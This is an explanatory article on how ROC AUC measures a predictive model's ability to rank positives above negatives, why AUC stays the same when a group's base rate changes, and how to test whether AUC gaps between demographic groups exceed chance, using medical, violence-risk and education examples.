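# Comparing a model's predictive power across demographic groups with ROC AUC

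## Scores, outcomes, base rates and the ROC curve

A predictive model estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as a malignant tumour or a loan default. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC, or just AUC) measures how well the model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. Radar engineers developed the curve during the Second World War to judge how well they could detect enemy objects, and psychologists, radiologists and machine learning researchers later adopted it. To check whether a model predicts as well for women as for men, one can compute the AUC separately for each group and compare the two numbers.

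The score is the number that a model gives each person. A higher score means a higher predicted chance of the outcome, but the score need not be a probability, as long as it puts people in order. A positive is a person who has the outcome, even a bad one such as cancer, and a negative is a person who does not. The base rate, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of a group that has the outcome. Since most decisions are yes or no, whoever uses the model has to choose a cutoff, the score above which people get, for example, an operation or a second interview.

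### Counting right and wrong at one cutoff

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real case. The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between a conservative and a more advanced operation. Doctors often recommend a cutoff of 10%. That amounts to accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for every one on a patient who does have cancer. In a validation study of 894 women, the counts at that cutoff were:

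| | Malignant (positive) | Benign (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Score below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Each of the usual rates is some of these counts divided by a total, and losing track of which total causes a lot of confusion.

| Quantity | Meaning | Counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of everyone who is positive | 434 / 894 | 49% |
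| True positive rate (sensitivity, recall) | share of positives above the cutoff | 414 / 434 | 95% |
| False positive rate (1 − specificity) | share of negatives above the cutoff | 164 / 460 | 36% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of those above the cutoff who are positive | 414 / 578 | 72% |
| Accuracy | share of everyone on the correct side | (414 + 296) / 894 | 79% |

The true and false positive rates each use one column of the count table, which contains people whose outcome is already known. Precision uses a row and gives the chance that the outcome follows a high score, which is closer to what a doctor with a new patient needs. Because a row mixes positives with negatives, precision depends heavily on how many of each there are. If ADNEX kept the same true and false positive rates in a clinic where only 5% of tumours were malignant, its precision would drop from 72%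 to about 12%.

### Calibration and log-odds

When scores are probabilities, it also matters whether they are the right size. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, an analyst groups people by prediction and counts, as in this invented example:

| Predicted probability | People | Positives expected | Positives observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 21 |
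| 40% | 100 | 40 | 58 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 41 |

The predictions in the top and bottom rows are close to the observed rates, but those in the middle row are much too low. ADNEX also underestimated risk over most of its range. Van Calster and colleagues counted 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of the model's predicted probabilities.

Repairs to probabilities usually work on a different scale. The odds of an outcome are the number of positives divided by the number of negatives, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

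| Positives per 100 people | Negatives per 100 people | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 2.20 |

Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but log-odds can be any number. An analyst can therefore add the same number to everyone's log-odds, which shifts all the probabilities up or down, without producing an impossible probability or changing the ranking.

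### An ROC curve by hand

A count table describes one cutoff. The ROC curve covers all cutoffs by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves. This example uses ten people, five positives and five negatives, to draw the curve. In each row, the two right-hand columns give the rates when the cutoff is just below that person's score.

| Score | Outcome | True positive rate | False positive rate |
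|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | positive | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.85 | positive | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.77 | negative | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.70 | positive | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.61 | positive | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.54 | negative | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.43 | negative | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.36 | positive | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.22 | negative | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | negative | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the cutoff is higher than every score, nobody is above it, so both rates are zero and the curve starts in the bottom left corner of the plot. The cutoff then moves down past one person at a time. Each positive adds a fifth to the true positive rate and moves the curve up a step, while each negative adds a fifth to the false positive rate and moves it a step to the right. After ten steps the curve reaches the top right corner.

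The area under the staircase consists of five columns, one for each negative, and each column is 0.2 wide. Their heights are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, which add up to 4.0. The AUC is therefore 4.0 × 0.2 = 0.80.

The AUC can also be found by counting pairs of one positive and one negative. Five positives and five negatives make 25 pairs. Two positives outscore the negative at 0.77, four outscore the one at 0.54, four outscore the one at 0.43, and all five outscore each of the last two. The positive therefore has the higher score in 20 of the 25 pairs, or 0.80, the same as the area under the curve. The two methods must agree because the height of the column over each negative is the share of positives who outscore that person, and the area is the average of those shares. So the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative. Statisticians call this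 ability to separate positives from negatives "discrimination", which here does not mean prejudice.

Real scores often tie. When a positive and a negative share a score, the curve moves diagonally, cutting one cell of the grid in half, and the pair counts as one half. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained the pair interpretation to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, using brain scans as an example. A single reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of these patients, 58 were normal and 51 were not, which makes 2,958 pairs. The reader gave the abnormal image the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, the same rating in 310 and the lower rating in 161. Counting each tie as a half gives 2,642 out of 2,958, or 0.893, which equals the area under the plotted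 curve when straight lines join its points. Hanley and McNeil stress that this equality holds whatever the shape of the two score distributions. They credit the underlying results to Green and Swets's work on signal detection and to Bamber's on the link to the Wilcoxon test, an older statistic based on the same pair counting.

An AUC of 1.0 means that every positive outscores every negative. At 0.5, the model does no better than chance at picking the positive from a pair of one positive and one negative, and its ROC curve follows the diagonal. Below 0.5, negatives tend to outscore positives. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, so in roughly 91% of pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour, it gave the malignant tumour the higher score.

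Van Calster and colleagues point out that no AUC between 0.5 and 1 marks the point where a model becomes useful, because the AUC doesn't reflect how harmful each kind of mistake is. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10% cutoff.

### Why people compare groups, and how

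A single performance figure for a whole population can hide poor performance for some of the people in it. The best-known medical example is a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, described in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026). A model used in the United States to predict patients' future health needs underestimated the needs of Black patients compared with those of white patients. Its developers had used health-care costs as a proxy for need, but Black patients had historically had less access to care, so less was spent on them at the same level of illness. The model's overall performance looked good, and the bias was discovered only after deployment. Calculating an AUC for each group, with costs as the outcome, could well have missed it too, because this method assumes that the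 recorded outcome is correct.

There is little agreement on how to make the comparison. Matos and colleagues searched the literature on clinical prediction models from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 different fairness metrics in 42 articles. (The 2025 preprint, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, lists 62 metrics from 41 articles.) Researchers had designed only 19 of the 63 for health care. Thirty-three require a cutoff, and Matos and colleagues criticize many of these because the choice of cutoff is often arbitrary. Twelve, including AUC, concern discrimination. Only one measures whether decisions based on the model do patients more good than harm.

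The examples in the review use different metrics, which makes their results hard to compare. Byrd and colleagues tested a commercial index that warns of deterioration in hospital patients. They divided each group's AUC by that of a reference group, and the ratio was above 1 for most groups and 0.93 for patients of unknown ethnicity. Yang and colleagues compared false positive rates among intensive care patients at a cutoff of 0.5, which they chose for demonstration. Davis and colleagues compared the accuracy of models of surgical complications among US veterans over ten years. The gap in accuracy between Black and white patients widened for the model that predicts pneumonia.

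Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUCs across groups, provided calibration is compared as well, and advise against comparing accuracy. They also caution that a drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 between two groups may matter to patients very differently than a drop from 0.70 to 0.60.

In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found none that evaluated a fairness metric. This is partly because they do not count comparing AUCs across sex or race as a fairness metric, whereas Matos and colleagues do. They described such comparisons as "somewhat common". The main omission they identified was a discussion of what a difference between groups implies.

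### Two groups with the same AUC

The problem with accuracy is easiest to see in an invented example where the model separates positives from negatives equally well in two groups, A and B. Half the people in group A are positives, compared with one in ten in group B. In both groups, the raw scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 1.5 for positives and 0 for negatives. These scores are not probabilities, and some are below zero.

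With a cutoff of 1.5, half the positives in each group score above it, and so do 6.7% of the negatives. Accuracy is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 93.3%, or 72%, in group A. In group B it is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 93.3%, or 89%. A report that listed only these two numbers would suggest that the model works much better for group B. Other cutoffs give other verdicts:

| Cutoff | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B |
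|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 72% | 89% |

The model separates positives from negatives equally well in the two groups in every row of this table. Only the weight that accuracy gives to positives and negatives differs. Negatives make up nine tenths of group B, so its accuracy mostly reflects the share of negatives classified correctly, which is larger at a high cutoff. A rule that ignores the scores and calls everyone in group B negative would be right 90% of the time, slightly better than the model at its best cutoff in the table. Van Calster and colleagues make the general point that the further a base rate is from one half, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy with such a rule.

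A gap in accuracy between groups can therefore come from differences in how well the model separates people who have the outcome from those who don't, in how common the outcome is, or in both. The accuracy figures alone don't show which of these explains the widening gap for pneumonia among veterans.

The AUC within each group, or within-group AUC, addresses only the separation. In the example it takes one line to work out. Draw a random positive and a random negative from the same group and subtract the second score from the first. The difference follows a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the positive outscores the negative whenever the difference is above zero:

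AUC = Φ(1.5 / √2) = Φ(1.061) ≈ 0.856

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The AUC is 0.856 in both group A and group B, so the AUC gap, the difference between the within-group AUCs, is zero. The calculation doesn't use the base rates of 50% and 10%.

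## Why AUC does not depend on a group's base rate

Because of how the AUC is computed, the base rates dropped out of the calculation for groups A and B, and they would have done so with score distributions of any shape.

### Computing the AUC within each group

To get within-group AUCs, an analyst takes people the model was not trained on, splits them by group, and computes each AUC from that group's members only. Counting every pair is slow in a large group, but ranks give the same answer. The lowest score in the group gets rank 1, the next lowest rank 2, and so on, with tied people sharing the average of their ranks. If the group has P positives and N negatives, and the ranks of the positives add up to R, then

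AUC = (R − P(P + 1)/2) / (P × N)

A positive's rank is the number of people in the group who scored no higher, including positives. The subtraction removes the positives from the sum of these ranks, leaving the number of pairs in which a positive outscored a negative. The five positives in the ten-person example have ranks 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 35, so the AUC is (35 − 15) / 25 = 0.80, as before.

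In Python, a function in the scikit-learn library does this work, and a short loop covers all the groups:

```python
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score

for name, rows in data.groupby("group"):
    print(name, roc_auc_score(rows["outcome"], rows["score"]))
```

The documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source library for comparing models across groups, has a worked example with hospital records of diabetes patients. In Fairlearn's *Plotting ROC curves by sensitive feature*, a decision tree predicts which patients will return to hospital. Its AUC is 0.623 overall, and by race it is:

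| Group, as labelled in the data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Asian | 0.733 |
| Other | 0.681 |
| Hispanic | 0.677 |
| Unknown | 0.626 |
| African American | 0.625 |
| Caucasian | 0.619 |

The function needs scores. Passing it yes-or-no decisions gives a plausible but wrong number, because the ROC curve then has only one cutoff. For groups A and B, decisions at a cutoff of 1.5 would give an AUC of 0.72 instead of 0.856. AUC is undefined for a group with no positives or no negatives, because the group has no positive-negative pairs to compare.

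### Changing the ratio of positives to negatives

At a cutoff t, the two rates that make up a group's ROC curve are

true positive rate = P(score > t | positive)

false positive rate = P(score > t | negative)

where the vertical bar means "among". The first is a share of the group's positives and the second a share of its negatives. Suppose the group gains many more negatives, whose scores have the same distribution as those of the negatives already in it. The share of negatives above each cutoff stays the same, and nothing has happened to the positives. Every point on the ROC curve therefore stays where it was, and so does the area under it.

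Counting pairs gives the same result. If each negative in the ten-person example is replaced with nine negatives who have the same score as the original, the base rate falls from 50% to 10%. There are now 225 pairs instead of 25, and the positive has the higher score in 180 of them instead of 20, so the AUC is still 0.80. The guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) has a larger example with two cohorts. Each has 100 positives, but one has 100 negatives and the other has 1,900. Within each class, the scores have the same distribution in both cohorts, and both cohorts have an AUC of 0.934.

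Prati and Johari (2026) give a general version of the argument in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*. The AUC is the average, over positives, of the share of negatives that each one outscores. This average does not change when the classes grow or shrink, provided the distribution of those shares stays the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes the equivalent property that the AUC is what one would get by drawing people from a population in which half are positive. Comparing within-group AUCs therefore amounts to comparing the groups after setting each one's base rate to 50%.

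The proof assumes that positives have the same score distribution in every group, and that negatives do too. This holds under what statisticians call label shift, where groups differ in base rate but positives look alike in every group and so do negatives. Groups A and B fit this description exactly, but real groups may not. In a paper on violence risk assessment tools, Singh (2013) calls it a misconception that sensitivity and specificity are intrinsic properties of an instrument, because the base rate influences them. This doesn't contradict the proof. A hospital may have a higher base rate than a family doctor because it receives sicker patients, and its positives may also be more severe cases, which are easier to recognize. The model's AUC would then be higher at the hospital because the positives there have higher scores, and adding more positives of the same kind would not raise it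 further. So two groups with different base rates can have different AUCs, but the difference in base rates cannot by itself be the cause.

### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Bayes's theorem separates what the base rate contributes to a prediction from what the score contributes. In terms of odds, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the outcome in the group before anyone looks at a score: 1 in group A, and 1/9 in group B. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given score is among positives than among negatives. For the normal distributions in the running example, it equals exp(1.5 × score − 1.125) in both groups. Multiplying it by each group's prior odds and converting back to probabilities gives:

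| Score | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the outcome in group A | Chance of the outcome in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 25% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2.25 | 9.5 | 90% | 51% |

The AUC and the likelihood ratio depend only on how scores are distributed among positives and among negatives, not on the prior odds. The AUC is therefore the same in both groups, even though a score of 1.5 means a 75% chance of the outcome in one and a 25% chance in the other.

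The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman made the same separation with real data. Mossman (1994), in *Further Comments on Portraying the Accuracy of Violence Predictions*, compared a statistical formula for predicting violence by released offenders with nurses' judgments of which newly admitted patients would attack someone. The last row but one follows from the published counts:

| | Formula, offenders | Nurses, inpatients |
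|---|---|---|
| People | 618 | 149 |
| Base rate of violence | 31% | 17% |
| Likelihood ratio in the highest risk category | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Share of that category who were violent | 61% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.713 |

The AUCs of the formula and the nurses do not differ significantly, and their likelihood ratios are close. The formula looks much better than the nurses when they are compared by the shares of people who were violent, but those shares depend on the base rate. If the inpatients had had the offenders' base rate, a "high" rating from a nurse would have meant a 59% chance of violence.

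AUC depends on how features, and the scores computed from them, are distributed among people with the outcome and among people without it. The probability of the outcome given a person's features is a different quantity, the posterior, which already contains the base rate. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) builds a theory on this difference, in which discrimination depends on the features given the outcome and calibration depends on the outcome given the features. In the paper's simulation of a diagnostic test, the base rate was 20% in a screening programme, 33% at a general practice and 50% in a hospital. A model trained in one of these settings kept its AUC in the others but lost its calibration. A model can instead keep its calibration while its AUC changes under covariate shift, where people with the same features have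 the same risk in every group but the groups differ in their mix of features.

### Measures that do change with the base rate

Several other common measures depend on both the base rate and how well the model separates positives from negatives. The table compares them in the running example. The last row assumes that each group's scores have been converted into calibrated probabilities.

| Measure | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 10%) |
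|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| True positive rate at cutoff 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate at cutoff 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Precision at cutoff 1.5 | 88% | 45% |
| Accuracy at cutoff 1.5 | 72% | 89% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.155 | 0.068 |

The model looks better for group A when judged by precision and better for group B when judged by accuracy. Precision again follows from Bayes's theorem. A score above the cutoff is 50 / 6.7, or about 7.5, times as common among positives as among negatives. The posterior odds are therefore 7.5 in group A, a precision of 88%, and 7.5 / 9 = 0.83 in group B, a precision of 45%.

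In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) tested a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Its accuracy differed significantly between patient subgroups, mostly in line with their base rates, but they found no significant differences in AUC.

#### The precision-recall area

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the true positive rate) as the cutoff moves. Analysts often prefer the area under this curve when the outcome is rare. A model that ranks people at random has an expected area roughly equal to the base rate, so 0.48 is a much better result in group B, where chance gives 0.10, than it would be in group A, where chance gives 0.50. In the two cohorts from *Model validation in machine learning*, which both have an AUC of 0.934, the precision-recall area is 0.918 at a base rate of 50% and 0.463 at 5%. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that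 the precision-recall area is not meaningfully comparable between groups with different base rates.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show where the dependence comes from. They use the score of each positive in turn as the cutoff and average over the positives:

AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of (false positive rate / share of everyone above the cutoff)

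The base rate enters the second formula twice, through the share of negatives and through the share of everyone above the cutoff. Dividing by the share above the cutoff also gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, where that share is small. In the ten-person example, a negative scored 0.77 ranks directly above a positive scored 0.70, and a negative scored 0.43 ranks directly above a positive scored 0.36. Swapping either pair raises the AUC by 0.04. The precision-recall area, computed as the average precision at the five positives, rises by 0.050 when the higher pair is swapped and by 0.018 when the lower pair is swapped.

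This affects groups differently because people from a group with a low base rate tend to have low scores. McDermott and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated for such a group and the group's base rate is low enough, the swap that most improves the precision-recall area will almost certainly be between two members of the other group. A developer who picks models by this measure would then mostly improve predictions for the group in which the outcome is more common.

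They tested this in a simulation with two groups whose base rates were 5% and 1%. Starting from an AUC of about 0.85, they repeatedly corrected whichever ranking error would most improve the chosen measure. Optimizing the AUC improved both groups together, but optimizing the precision-recall area improved the group with the higher base rate more. In a more realistic version, they chose among 15 random reshufflings of the scores at each step, and optimizing the precision-recall area lowered the AUC of the group with the lower base rate. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups' base rates were similar. Where the base rates were further apart, the precision-recall area favoured the group with the higher base rate more than the AUC did.

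McDermott and colleagues reject the widespread claim that the precision-recall area is generally better than AUC when positives are rare. They still see a use for it where false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern. Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling AUC misleading for rare outcomes. They think the precision-recall area gives lower values because it measures something else.

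#### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. For calibrated predictions, *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) reduces it to

Brier score = base rate × (1 − base rate) − variance of the predictions

The first term is the score of a forecaster who predicts the base rate for everyone. It is 0.25 in group A and 0.09 in group B, so group B scores much better even when the forecast does not separate anyone. One remedy is the Brier skill score, which measures how much the model improves on that forecaster's score. The improvement is 38% in group A and 24% in group B. The adjustment reverses the order of the groups but does not make them equal, so it does not remove the influence of the base rate.

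Prati and Johari suggest splitting the Brier score into the average squared error among positives and the average among negatives. Each is an average within one class, so neither changes with the base rate as long as the predicted probabilities keep the same distribution within each class.

### Rescaling a group's scores

The AUC also stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. Such a transformation keeps higher scores higher and equal scores equal, so every pair of a positive and a negative counts exactly as before. Each group's AUC uses only pairs from that group, so the result also holds when each group gets a different transformation.

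Rounding scores can change the AUC, as can sorting them into "low", "medium" and "high". Both can turn unequal scores into ties, and each new tie counts as half a correctly ranked pair, whether or not the pair was ranked correctly before.

Because of this invariance, AUC gives no information about calibration. In the running example, the formula that converts scores into calibrated probabilities for group A is

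probability = 1 / (1 + exp(1.125 − 1.5 × score))

For group B, the log-odds have to be lower by ln 9, or about 2.2, because its prior odds are nine times smaller. Suppose a developer overlooks this and uses group A's formula for everyone. In group B, the results are:

| | With group A's formula | With group B's own formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted probability | 35% | 10% |
| Share who are positive | 10% | 10% |
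| Brier score | 0.155 | 0.068 |
| AUC | 0.856 | 0.856 |

With the wrong formula, the predictions are on average three and a half times too high. Their Brier score is worse than the 0.09 from predicting 10% for every member of the group. The AUC is the same in both columns and equals group A's, so an analyst who compared only AUCs would not notice the error.

The guide *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) includes a similar demonstration with three sets of probabilities that rank people identically. All three have an AUC of 0.825, but their Brier scores and calibration differ. If a model's scores misstate the gap in base rates between groups, they are miscalibrated in a way that within-group AUCs cannot reveal.

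### How violence-risk research adopted the AUC

Researchers who study violence had reason to want a measure that does not depend on the base rate, because violence was much more common in some of their samples than in others. The samples ranged from psychiatric inpatients followed for a week to released offenders followed for years. In a 1981 book, the psychologist John Monahan concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in at most one in three of their predictions of violence. US Supreme Court justices cited this work in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, and the finding gave such predictions a lasting reputation for inaccuracy.

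Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, uses an airport metal detector to show why the share of alarms that are false is misleading. Suppose the alarm sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and 10% of unarmed ones, and one passenger in a thousand is armed. Out of a million passengers, the detector catches 999 of the 1,000 who carry weapons, but it also stops 99,900 who don't. About 99% of its alarms are false, even though it separates armed from unarmed passengers very well.

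One of the studies behind Monahan's conclusion fits this pattern. Clinicians predicted that 49 of 435 people would be violent, and only 35% of those 49 were. But the rate in the whole sample was 11%, so the people the clinicians picked out were about three times as likely as average to be violent. Mossman estimates the AUC of these predictions at 0.76.

Mossman (1994), in *Assessing Predictions of Violence*, reanalysed 58 data sets from 44 published studies with ROC methods and found that mental health professionals predicted violence substantially better than chance. Rice and Harris (1995), in *Violent Recidivism*, then argued that ROC methods are independent of both the base rate and the cutoff. They illustrated this by varying the base rate among 799 previously violent men, using follow-ups of 3.5, 6 and 10 years, different definitions of violent recidivism, and a high-risk subgroup. None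 of these changes simply adds more negatives of the same kind. A longer follow-up, for instance, turns some negatives into positives, which can alter the distribution of scores in both classes. The proof alone therefore doesn't guarantee that AUC stays constant in such a test.

In machine learning, Bradley (1997) also recommended AUC over accuracy for evaluating learning algorithms, partly because AUC does not vary with the base rate. According to *Risk assessment and receiver operating characteristic curves*, most studies in violence research now rely on AUC as evidence that an instrument is valid.

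*Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikatoren im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (Krafft, 2017), a German master's thesis on tools that predict reoffending, argues that precision among the highest-scoring people is closer than AUC to what a judge needs to know. On data from COMPAS, a risk tool used by US courts, the two measures differed by as much as 0.48. The thesis makes a good argument against using AUC to decide how far to trust a high score, but a weaker one against using it to compare groups, because precision depends on each group's base rate.

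### The AUC Gap in education research

In *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023) built models to predict which first-year students at four US universities would return the following autumn. Fewer than 60% returned at one university, and 98% returned at another. Predicting that every student would return would be 98% accurate at the second university, so they chose AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, over accuracy.

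Many fairness metrics assume that one prediction is desirable, such as approval for a loan, and check whether groups receive it equally often. Gardner and colleagues considered neither prediction an advantage in itself, because a prediction can help a student only if it is correct. Their goal was "equitable predictive performance", meaning that the model should predict equally well for every subgroup. To measure this, they defined the AUC Gap:

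AUC Gap = highest within-group AUC − lowest within-group AUC

AUC can be compared across any number of groups, including overlapping ones such as women and Hispanic students. In *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias*, Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2023) recommended this measure to teams developing software to improve mathematics results in low-income middle schools, so that the teams could compare their results on a common scale. For models that predict more than two outcomes, they suggest computing an AUC for each outcome against all the others. They also note that the measure does not identify the source of a bias.

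The gap between the highest and lowest group AUCs leaves out information about the individual groups. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses this gap as its main fairness metric but cautions that its size alone does not show how the difference arose. The gap can shrink because the worst-served group's AUC rose or because the best-served group's AUC fell, so any report of the gap should also include each group's AUC.

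Another option is to compare each group with the whole population. The monitoring method in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) flags a group if its AUC is below the overall AUC by more than a set tolerance. The two approaches can give very different results. In Fairlearn's hospital example, the AUC Gap is 0.733 − 0.619 = 0.114, but the lowest AUC, for Caucasian patients, is less than 0.005 below the overall figure, and no other group is below it. The gap is large because the AUC for Asian patients is unusually high. The published output does not include the number of patients in each group, which would help show whether that high AUC is reliable.

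## Testing whether an AUC gap is larger than chance

The high AUC for Asian patients in Fairlearn's hospital example may be partly due to chance. A different sample of patients would have given a different AUC, possibly a very different one if only a few of the Asian patients returned to hospital. Before looking for the cause of a gap, an analyst needs to know whether chance alone could produce one that large.

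### How precise a group's AUC is

The base rate does not change a group's true AUC, but it affects how precisely a sample can estimate it. When the outcome is rare, the estimate depends on a few positives, and one unusual positive can move it a long way. The standard error measures this imprecision as the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a group with P positives, N negatives and an AUC of A, Hanley and McNeil give

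standard error = √( [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N) )

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. The formula includes them because the P × N pairs are not independent, since a positive with an unusually low score will rank below the negative in many pairs.

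Q₁ and Q₂ depend on the score distributions. Hanley and McNeil found, however, that the standard error barely changed when they switched between normal, gamma and exponential distributions with the same AUC. They therefore suggest using the values for exponential distributions, which need only the AUC:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.80 in two groups of very different size. Then Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711, and the formula gives:

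| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 500 | 20 |
| Negatives | 4,500 | 380 |
| Standard error of the AUC | 0.012 | 0.060 |
| Range of 95% of estimates | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.92 |

The groups contain different people, so the sampling errors in their AUCs are independent and the squared standard errors add. The standard error of the difference is √(0.012² + 0.060²), or about 0.061, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 0.12. Even if the model worked equally well in both groups, one sample in twenty would have a gap larger than 0.12. An observed gap smaller than this is weak evidence of a real difference.

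Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group's 20 positives. Increasing that group's negatives from 380 to 10,000 would leave the standard error of its AUC at 0.060, while adding 20 positives would lower it to 0.043.

### Hanley-McNeil, DeLong or a bootstrap

The Hanley-McNeil formula needs only an AUC and the numbers of positives and negatives, which makes it useful for planning a study or checking a published one. It can be inaccurate because it makes an assumption about the score distributions. With 1,000 people from each of groups A and B in the running example, the formula matches the true standard error of 0.012 for group A but gives 0.024 for group B, about a quarter higher than the true value of 0.019.

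It can also be much too low. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, simulated studies in which every group had the same AUC. A test at the 5% level should flag 5% of such studies, but with this formula it flagged up to 31%. The worst case was an extreme distribution in which each positive scored either above all the negatives or below all of them. They also tried an upper bound on the variance, due to Birnbaum and Klose, that holds for any continuous scores:

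variance ≤ A(1 − A) / (P or N, whichever is smaller)

With the bound, the test flagged at most 8.6% of the studies with equal AUCs, but it also missed more real gaps. When one group's true AUC was 0.10 lower, the test typically detected the gap in 37% of studies, compared with 71% using the Hanley-McNeil formula. In the example with 20 positives, the bound widens the margin from 0.12 to 0.18.

An analyst who has the individual scores can use DeLong's method instead, which makes no assumption about their distribution. It is the default in Stata's *roctab* command, and the *pROC* package for R can compare ROC curves from separate groups. The method starts from the shares behind the pair counts. In the ten-person example, the positives outscore 100%, 100%, 80%, 80% and 40% of the negatives, and these shares have a variance of 0.06. The shares of positives who outscore each negative are 40%,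 80%, 80%, 100% and 100%, also with a variance of 0.06. DeLong's method divides each variance by the number of people behind it and adds the results:

variance of the AUC = 0.06 / 5 + 0.06 / 5 = 0.024

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.155, so the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 1.10, which exceeds the maximum possible AUC of 1. DeLong's method is unreliable in groups this small. It also fails when every positive has a higher score than every negative, giving an AUC of 1, because all the shares are then 100% and the estimated variance is zero regardless of group size. Sutariya and Petersen use Newcombe's formula instead in groups of 50 or fewer and whenever the AUC is exactly 1.

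A bootstrap needs no formula. The analyst draws people from the group at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then computes its AUC. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the AUCs forms a confidence interval. In a group with few positives, drawing positives and negatives separately is safer, because otherwise some samples will contain no positives.

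To test a gap between two groups, the analyst divides it by the standard error of the difference. The 0.08 gap in the example above is 1.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.19. If the two groups had the same true AUC, a gap at least this large would appear 19% of the time.

Sutariya and Petersen use a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one. Simple shuffling can mislead when groups differ in base rate. If groups A and B were the same size, both shuffled groups would have a base rate of about 30%, and their AUCs would be less noisy than those of the real groups. The test therefore divides every gap, real or shuffled, by its own standard error.

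### Why the highest-minus-lowest gap is above zero

Even if several groups have the same true AUC, one will come out highest by luck and another lowest. The more groups there are, the further apart these two tend to be. If every group's AUC has a standard error of 0.03 and normally distributed errors, the gaps between equal groups are:

| Number of groups | Average gap | Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
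|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0.076 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.134 |

Fairlearn's example has six groups and a gap of 0.114. With standard errors of 0.03, that would be unremarkable.

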